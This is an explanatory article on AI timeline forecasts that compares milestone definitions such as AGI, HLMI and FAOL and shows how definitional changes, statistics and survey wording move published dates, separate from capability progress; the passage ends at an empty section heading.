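# AI timeline forecasts: separating changed milestone definitions from capability progress

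## What a timeline forecast predicts, and the milestones in use

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loose name for AI that can do almost everything a person can do. Officials, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts. Forecasters make them by surveying researchers, pooling many people's guesses on forecasting platforms, or extending measured trends in computing power and test scores.

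In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar survey in autumn 2023 put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year.

The forecast may have moved by thirteen years at once because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous survey and many researchers concluded that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. But the survey team had also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, and respondents who had spent a year with chatbots may have interpreted "every task" differently. In other cases, the milestone changed between forecasts. Telling these causes apart requires knowing which event a forecaster is dating and which statistic was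 used to produce the published year.

### Probabilities over dates

A published date usually summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each future year. Headlines usually report the median, the year in which this chance passes 50%. The mode is the single most likely year of arrival, when the chance rises fastest. For AI, the median tends to be later than the mode because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could still be a century away, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates.

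One forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is skewed toward later dates. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085, so his median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th.

Comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another can suggest that forecasters changed their minds when they did not. The same group had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the year in its title was a modal prediction. When the new model appeared, several newspapers compared its median with the old mode and reported a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters called the comparison wrong, though they granted that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently. Their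 timelines had lengthened, but comparing different statistics made the delay look larger.

Forecasts from a group can be combined in different ways. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected 170 responses in 2012 and 2013, asking for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The median of the 50% answers was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents chose very distant years (the form allowed years up to 5000). Grace and colleagues instead fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

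The same forecasts can yield two different "medians", because the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from the middle respondent's median. Suppose three people have medians of 2035, 2040 and 2150, and give the milestone a 65%, 50% and 5% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2040. The middle median is 2040, but the averaged curve is only at 40% in that year and reaches 50% some time later.

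Some forecasts are also conditional, giving a date that assumes the milestone is reached at all. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

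The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the milestone arrives before 2100 and *G(t)* is the conditional chance that it has arrived by year *t*, the unconditional chance is *p* × *G(t)*. For 2050, that is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median is the year when *G(t)* reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is between 2050 and 2065, probably in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may not come from the same person. Even so, comparing the conditional 2050 with another group's unconditional median makes this panel's forecast look several years earlier than it is.

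Some conditions are less obvious. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", which 4.1% did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question, but left those answers out of the averages. Using a gamma curve has a similar effect, because the curve always climbs to 100% eventually, which rules out "never". Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A forecaster who fears a war or a collapse of research funding would give a later date without that instruction.

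### Capability, deployment and social effect

Forecasts also predict dates for different kinds of events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when businesses and the public use it in ordinary products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

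Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast its economic effects. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right. Their predictions conflict only if AI must transform the labor market within fifteen years of matching human ability, but economic effects can take longer than that. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories did so.

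The lag between capability and its effect on employment isn't constant, so adding a fixed number of years to a capability forecast doesn't give a labour forecast. Software can spread quickly over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment. Changing the milestone from "AGI exists" to "AGI changes employment" moves the forecast date later by an unknown number of years, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same.

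### The main milestones

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is one of the most quoted definitions of AGI, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the charter to 2018. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or excellent ones. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes systems "generally smarter than humans", without referring to work.

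The charter also does not settle whether AGI must handle physical work. Older ideas of a general machine included it. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions dropped physical work when machines kept struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which made the milestone easier to reach under the same name.

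Survey researchers have preferred longer definitions. Grace and colleagues, whose survey is part of a series by the research group AI Impacts, define two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to every occupation. For both, they tell respondents to ignore work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless say that FAOL requires economic deployment. The survey's wording rules that out, although Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read it that way.

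Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on society. The usual definition, from the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) chose a narrower threshold, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that the field had not agreed on a threshold. They left the term out of their questionnaire and asked respondents when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid for, so the questions were about capability rather than social effect.

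Forecasters often conflate transformative AI with AGI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which started from the computing power of the human brain, gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both report this as a date for AGI, although the AI Futures Project gives the correct term in a footnote.

Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, runs a question on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on general AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says the harder question has four conditions, including one on robotics. It finds the question too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

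The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI, except to refer loosely to a group of milestones. One milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Another, the Automated Coder (AC), covers only programming. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) counts it as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, even if it fires no one. An earlier milestone from the group, the superhuman coder, was much more demanding. It required an AI as productive as a company would be if it replaced each of its programmers with 30 copies of its best one, all working 30 times as fast.

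The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is the most detailed of the work-based definitions. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote to its own article, however, the institute describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder than the milestone in the main text.

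The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Milestone | Wording, in short | Used by | Human standard | Physical work | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (charter) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | "Humans", level open | Not stated | Not stated | Capability |
| HLMI (2012–13) | Carries out most human professions | Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Not excluded | No | Capability |
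| HLMI (since 2016) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | Human workers, level open | Yes | Yes, cheaper than humans | Capability |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | Human workers, level open | Yes | Yes, cheaper than humans | Capability |
| Transformative AI (historical) | Change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Karnofsky, Cotra | None | Only through its effects | Only through its effects | Social effect |
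| Transformative AI (share of work) | Replaces humans in half or more of useful work | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | None in the definition; typical human in the questions | Not excluded | No | Social effect; capability in the questions |
| Weakly general AI | A set of tests without robotics | Metaculus | Varies by test | No | No | Capability |
| General AI | Four conditions, including robotics | Metaculus | Varies by test | Yes | No | Capability |
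| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | Top experts | No | Not stated | Capability |
| AC | Company would rather lose its engineers than AI coding | AI Futures Project | The company's own engineers | No | Not stated | Capability, inside one company |
| AGI (panel) | Every mainly non-physical occupation, 90% of tasks | Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | No | Yes, at most five times human labour | Capability in a commercial product; a panel majority must agree |

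These milestones cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone sets a high human standard, but it excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost several times as much as a person. A machine that expensive would not meet the AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI, however well it worked. Which milestone a forecaster expects first depends on their views about robots and running costs, so no fixed number of years converts one date into the other.

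### One label, two definitions

HLMI appears twice in the table because survey researchers have used the name for two different events. Müller and Bostrom coined it to avoid terms already associated with particular camps. They defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". In hindsight, they wrote, they might have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work.

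For its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts used a question that it described as much like Müller and Bostrom's, "though with a refined definition". "Most professions" became "every task", and "at least as well as a typical human" became "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did two thirds of all professions as well as the average practitioner, at twice the wage, would be an HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but would fall far short of AI Impacts' definition. It is hard to imagine a machine that met only the AI Impacts definition, so a forecaster with consistent beliefs should date that milestone no earlier than Müller and Bostrom's, and probably a good deal later.

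The published medians for "HLMI" are, in order, 2040, 2061, 2060 and 2047, so the forecast moved about two decades later between the 2013 and 2016 surveys and has since moved most of the way back. The first figure is for a weaker milestone than the others, and it comes from different respondents, whose forecasts were combined by a different method. The jump from 2040 to 2061 is therefore no evidence that anyone became more pessimistic about AI.

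Sarma and colleagues mix the two definitions of HLMI. Their summary correctly describes the HLMI of recent surveys as machines outperforming humans at every task. But their methods chapter quotes Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI when reporting the gap of about seventy years that Grace and colleagues found between HLMI and FAOL. That wording makes the gap seem unsurprising, since it would mean that AI matches typical workers in most professions decades before it beats all workers in all of them. The respondents had instead dated "every task" and "every occupation", which are close to the same event, and Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising for that reason.

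80,000 Hours also misstates two milestone definitions. It describes HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys as machines doing every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, where the surveys say "and". Under the "or" wording, a machine that did the tasks more cheaply but worse would qualify. Its summary table attributes Metaculus's four-part definition to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Samotsvety (2023) used a single criterion, an adversarial Turing test in which judges try in earnest to tell the AI from a human who is in the top 5% and can consult experts. The test does not require a robot.

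### How much disagreement definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about timelines. They write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. They attribute the remaining disagreement to three disputes: whether larger versions of present systems will suffice for AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast capabilities will grow once AI does much of the research. The second dispute matters most for forecasts of deployment and social effects. The other two can divide forecasters even when they agree on the exact wording of a capability milestone.

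The conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The RAND team did not conduct a systematic review, collect its own data or estimate the size of the definitional share. The team discloses that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prose from outlines, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The reviewers list the conflation of distinct concepts among the recurring faults they corrected in the drafts. The confusion over HLMI is a fault of this kind that they did not correct, whether a model or a person introduced it.

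## Splitting a changed forecast into its causes

When a forecaster publishes a new median date, the change may reflect something learned about AI, a different milestone, or both. Write the median date as *m*(D, I), where D is the definition of the milestone and I is everything the forecaster knows or believes about AI and its pace. The old forecast is *m*(D0, I0) and the new one is *m*(D1, I1). To separate the two causes, bring in a third date, *m*(D0, I1), which is the date the forecaster would now give for the old milestone. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

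*m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D0, I0) = [*m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D0, I1)] + [*m*(D0, I1) − *m*(D0, I0)]

The left bracket is the definitional shift and the right bracket is the technical shift, because only the definition changes inside the left and only the information changes inside the right.

The calculation can also go through *m*(D1, I0), the date the forecaster would originally have given for the new milestone:

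*m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D0, I0) = [*m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D1, I0)] + [*m*(D1, I0) − *m*(D0, I0)]

Here the technical shift is on the left and the definitional shift is on the right. Both equations always hold, but they can give different sizes for the same two shifts.

### Why the order matters

Take an invented forecaster who would give these four dates:

| | Old information | New information |
|---|---|---|
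| Old definition | 2040 | 2034 |
| New definition | 2048 | 2038 |

The published date moves from 2040 to 2038. Under the old definition, the new information brings the date forward by six years, and switching definitions then pushes it back by four. If the definition changes first, the switch pushes the date back by eight years, and the new information then brings it forward by ten.

The two answers differ because the same news is worth six years for one milestone and ten for the other. The difference is the interaction between definition and information:

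*m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D1, I0) − *m*(D0, I1) + *m*(D0, I0) = 2038 − 2048 − 2034 + 2040 = −4

Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the order makes no difference only when all such interactions are zero.

News about AI progress rarely moves the forecast dates of different milestones by the same amount. If progress is twice as fast as a forecaster thought, a milestone ten years away moves five years closer, but one thirty years away moves fifteen years closer. A model that writes better software brings forward the automation of coding but may do little for a milestone that requires robots. A strict definition can also make the date depend on a few unusual cases. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author says that forecasters who use a crisp definition focus too much on the last 1% of remote jobs, some of which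 people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Better AI might hardly change the date when those jobs are automated.

Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for HLMI (every task) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for FAOL (every occupation) moved from 2164 to 2116. If someone compares the 2022 date for HLMI with the 2023 date for FAOL, the forecast seems to move 56 years later. The technical shift is 13 years earlier if measured on HLMI and 48 years earlier if measured on FAOL, so the definitional shift is 69 or 104 years later, respectively.

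Much of that interaction comes from measuring the change in years. Between the surveys, the forecast wait fell from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. These are drops of 37% and 35%, so the interaction nearly disappears when the change is measured as a proportion of the wait.

### Averaging the two orders

One way to get a single answer is to average each cause's contribution over every possible order of applying the causes. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory. In the invented example, the technical shift averages 8 years earlier (from 6 and 10) and the definitional shift averages 6 years later (from 4 and 8). The two shifts partly cancel, which leaves the published change of two years.

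Averaging splits the interaction equally between the two causes. Biewen objects to assigning any of it to either cause. He argues that if two people can achieve something only together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. For the example, he would report three numbers: changing only the definition moves the forecast 8 years later, changing only the information moves it 6 years earlier, and the interaction between the two changes moves it another 4 years earlier.

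In his own data, German incomes became more unequal between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, and tax changes account for 13% to 28% of the increase, depending on the order. Changes in labor market pay had moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where people usually pay no income tax, so the tax reforms affected fewer people.

The average also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the new information in the example consists of two discoveries, and the four-year interaction appears only when both discoveries and the new definition are present. If the discoveries count as separate causes, the definition gets a third of the interaction instead of half, and its share rises from 6 years to about 6.7, although none of the forecaster's dates has changed. General theory doesn't settle the choice either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) lists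 five conditions that a fair method should meet when causes vary by degrees, and proves that they single out one method, but only for a restricted class of functions. There is no particular reason to expect median dates to belong to that class.

A more serious problem is that forecasters usually publish only two of the four dates. A reader who sees only 2040 and 2038 cannot rule out that the forecaster learned nothing about AI and just switched to a slightly easier milestone. A forecaster can still supply *m*(D0, I1) by answering the old question today, which is enough to calculate the split in one order. The other missing date, *m*(D1, I0), is harder to get because people cannot set aside what they have since learned, though some study designs can provide it.

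When data are missing, comparing the two definitions can sometimes still put a limit on the technical shift. If anything that meets the new definition would also have met the old one, changing the definition cannot have made the forecast date earlier. So if the date moved two years earlier, the technical shift must have moved it earlier by at least two years. But if the date moved later under the stricter definition, even the direction of the technical shift is unknown.

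### Causes that a two-way split misses

Forecasters can change what they take a milestone to mean while its wording stays the same. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that he read the question as something like TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, although the question's written criteria might be met sooner. If he had later read those criteria literally, his forecast would have moved earlier without any change in his view of AI progress.

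When a forecaster reinterprets a milestone without saying so, the change counts as definitional because the forecast is now for a different event. This classification is disputable when AI's performance prompts the new reading. For example, a researcher who sees a chatbot pass exams and then fail at ordinary office work may start to read "every task" more strictly, but has also learned something about AI.

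A changed indicator requirement is harder to classify. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought AC would require. Time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years at 80% success to one year. His forecast no longer includes the time the time-horizon trend would take to rise from one year to three.

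He changed his mind about which score would be enough for AC, but the definition of AC stayed the same, so the shift was technical. A reader who had taken the three-year threshold as the operationalization of AC (the written test for the milestone) would call the shift definitional. The technical reading seems better because the forecasters never claimed that the threshold defined AC. They say in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

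A forecast can also change because the measurements behind it change. The same forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, which made them a poor test for rapidly improving models. Partly because version 1.1 showed a faster trend, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They also cited results from new models and a closer analysis of the existing data, but did not say how much each reason contributed.

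A better benchmark can correct a forecaster's beliefs, so its effect on the forecast normally counts as part of the technical shift, even though it makes no AI more capable. But if the milestone is defined as a score on that benchmark, replacing its tasks changes the milestone, and the shift is definitional.

A forecaster can also change a date by correcting a model. The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one did. The group said that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. In the two-way split, this kind of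 correction is technical because the milestone is the same and beliefs about the pace have changed, but it is not evidence that AI progress slowed.

A forecast can appear to change because it comes from different people, even when nobody has changed their mind. The AI Futures Project's website originally displayed results based on Lifland's parameters, and several newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view, so they were comparing Kokotajlo's old forecast with Lifland's new one. Surveys have the same problem when the pool of respondents changes, as it did when AI Impacts invited researchers from more venues in 2023.

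The reported statistic can also change, even when the date stays the same. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the modal date in *AI 2027* was originally close to Kokotajlo's median, but that the median moved later before the scenario came out. A model's forecast can also be reported as the date produced by setting every parameter to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulations in which the parameters vary. Changes of statistic or respondents are neither changes in the milestone's definition nor technical progress, so an analyst should remove their effects before splitting the rest of the change in the forecast.

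The conditions attached to a forecast are part of its definition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new condition makes the date earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for delays, even if nothing else changes.

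Separating all these causes at once is rarely possible. A complete split among only five causes needs 32 forecast dates, one for each combination of old and new versions of the causes, and there are 120 orders in which to introduce the five changes.

### Whether forecasts should move predictably

Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A long run of revisions in one direction looks like a mistake, since the forecasters could apparently have made a larger revision at the start. A sound argument supports this suspicion when the forecast is the probability of a fixed event.

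Let the event be that some AI passes a particular written test by the end of 2035, and let *p*ₜ be a forecaster's probability for it today. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows now] = *p*ₜ

This holds because *p*ₜ is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging first over what the forecaster might learn next year gives the same expected value. A forecaster at 40% may think they are equally likely to be at 60% or 20% next year, but if they were sure they would be at 60%, they should already be at 60%. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

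The rule applies to the average over all possible outcomes, so the actual series of forecasts can still move steadily in one direction. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The correct probability starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first day and 57% after the second, and reaches 0% after the last. Before each of these rolls, the forecaster can be 90% sure that the probability will fall, but the 10% chance that it will jump to 100% offsets the expected fall.

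The rule also requires the event to stay fixed. If the definition changes, or forecasters start to interpret it differently, the old and new probabilities refer to different events, and a coherent forecaster's forecasts can move in a predictable direction.

The rule doesn't hold for median dates, even when the definition is fixed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2032 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, and expects to learn next year which it will be. The median is now 2032, and next year it will either stay there or move to 2060, so on average it moves 11.2 years later. With the percentages swapped, the median starts at 2060 and can only move earlier. In both cases, the expected change in the forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by 2040 is zero.

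A median forecast can also move predictably as time passes. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then 14 years away. If a year passes without AGI, which is 95% likely, the median moves one year later. If AGI does arrive that year, the date moves 13 years earlier. On average, the median moves 0.3 years later per year. The mean date is 20 years away and has no expected drift, because a 95% chance of moving one year later balances a 5% chance of moving 19 years earlier.

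Steady movement is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test for probability forecasts. The test compares the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, *p*, with the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For a coherent forecaster, the two are equal on average. A single series can fail the test by swinging too much, but no single series of very small changes can prove that a forecaster is irrational. The paper also shows that any pattern in a series of expected values, such as mean dates, could be likely for a rational forecaster, unless something is known about the range of possible outcomes.

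Many series together can reveal slow updating, but the evidence from general forecasting is mixed. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examines about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and finds that forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum, which disappeared within two days. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Neither result rules out slow updating about AGI over several years. AI forecasts are also poorly suited to such a test because the same breakthroughs move all of them, so ten AI milestones moving earlier together may reflect one surprise.

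When forecasts move earlier many times in a row, forecasters may have been slow to react, met a series of real surprises, or started forecasting an easier milestone. The revisions don't show which of these happened, and they are not a reason to subtract a few more years in anticipation of the next one.

### Later dates and longer waits

A forecast's median date can move later without the wait getting longer. The wait is the median date minus the date of the forecast, so it stays the same if the median moves one year later over one year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024 and 2028 in April 2025. His group treats a median year as the middle of that year, so the wait shortened slightly, from about 3.5 years to 3.2. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, almost five years away, so the wait had grown.

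The early AI Impacts surveys also look less stable when forecasts are measured in years remaining. The median date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the time from the survey to that date fell from 45 years to 38.

Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in older predictions, in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asked, though they caution that the dataset was small. A constant wait can mean that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance each year will also say "14 years away" every year until it arrives, and is correct to do so if the 5% is right.

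## Experiments that vary the wording of the question

Researchers can measure the effect of a definition without waiting for anyone to revise a forecast. They put two wordings into one survey and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. Random assignment gives the two groups, on average, the same expertise, optimism and news about AI. Any difference between their dates must therefore come from the wording or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. In the notation of the previous section, information stays at I1 for both groups, so the difference estimates *m*(D1, I1) − *m*(D0, I1), the definitional shift in the first equation.

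The groups also have to stay alike until the analysis. If one wording confuses people, they may skip the question or give contradictory answers that the researchers discard. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw a question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered it, so such losses are unlikely to explain differences of several decades.

A 2019 survey shows the problem with comparing two wordings without random assignment. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 289 recent conference authors when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The group's 50% date was 2060. They also asked respondents from the 2016 AI Impacts survey that survey's stricter question, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. The 49 whose answers they could match gave a 50% date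 of 2076. The stricter milestone came out 16 years later, as one would expect, but the second group had answered a similar survey three years before and agreed to do so again, so the difference could come from the wording, the people or chance.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has compared two wordings in each of its surveys. It asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Both milestones require machines that could work better and more cheaply than people, but HLMI covers every task, while FAOL is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable".

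Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first comparison, from a 2016 survey, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Most participants were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and as a group they gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. A smaller group was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which the researchers called "logically similar", and gave it a 50% chance within 122 years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues again randomly split participants into uneven groups, and received 1,714 valid answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, reports the results of a fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

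| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 259, 97 (before data cleaning) |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 1,714, 774 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 1,580 respondents in the whole analysis |

Chance differences between the groups could distort one comparison, but they are unlikely to produce a gap of more than fifty years in the same direction four times. The groups differ much less about the earliest plausible dates. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027, and the FAOL group gave a 10% chance by 2037.

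Both the size and the direction of the gap are surprising. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. A coherent forecaster should therefore consider FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and so date it no later. An occupation may also require someone to combine the tasks and take responsibility for the result, but combining tasks is arguably a task too, and it is hard to see why automating it would take another seventy years.

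The method of combining answers may enlarge the gap. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability curves, so a minority who consider the milestone almost impossible can make the 50% date much later. If 40% of a group gave FAOL practically no chance, the average would reach 50% only when the other 60% had reached an average of 83%. Half of the FAOL group also gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years away, so a 50% date 93 years away relies partly on fitted curves beyond that point. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement calls. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers for HLMI, changing the averaging method moved the date only from 2061 to 2058. FAOL may be more sensitive to the method because its dates are so distant.

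### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap. If respondents thought both questions were about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how a question is asked. But the two groups' questions differed in more than the change from "task" to "occupation".

Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last machines could take over, and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just said that machines won't be able to do a particular job for a century can hardly answer that they will be able to do every job in thirty years. The HLMI group didn't get these preliminary questions.

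Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so fear of a disruption could have made the FAOL dates later. The fear would have to be considerable to explain the whole gap. If the FAOL group would have given an 80% chance by 2116 assuming no disruption, they would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that delayed full automation past 2116 to reach the 50% they actually gave.

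In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest two more possible misreadings, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They might also take the question to be about when the machines will be adopted instead of when they will be feasible, as Sarma and colleagues did when describing FAOL.

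The forecasts for individual occupations help narrow down these explanations. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, and those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Grace and colleagues report figures of 109 and 124 years, respectively, for the job of AI researcher alone. An AI that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the contradiction already appears with a single occupation. That occupation also involves little physical work, which suggests that robotics isn't the main reason for the gap.

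The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last support the same conclusion. In 2023 the largest category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. The question about AI researchers may have made respondents think of the first category, but few of these answers suggest that they were waiting for better robots.

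The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to do a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper within 19 years, five years before HLMI, yet they dated the job of AI researcher later than HLMI. Neither the paper question nor the job question included the instruction about disruption, so its absence from the FAOL question probably doesn't explain the whole gap between HLMI and FAOL. Producing one paper is much less than a whole research career, but the answers fit the idea that people see a job as more than its tasks, or think about employers replacing staff when they read the name of an occupation.

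None of this is conclusive, because AI Impacts changed the noun, the preliminary questions and the instruction all at once. Random assignment shows that the three changes together moved the forecast date by decades, but not how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to vary each one separately, for example by giving some of the HLMI group the occupation questions first.

### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

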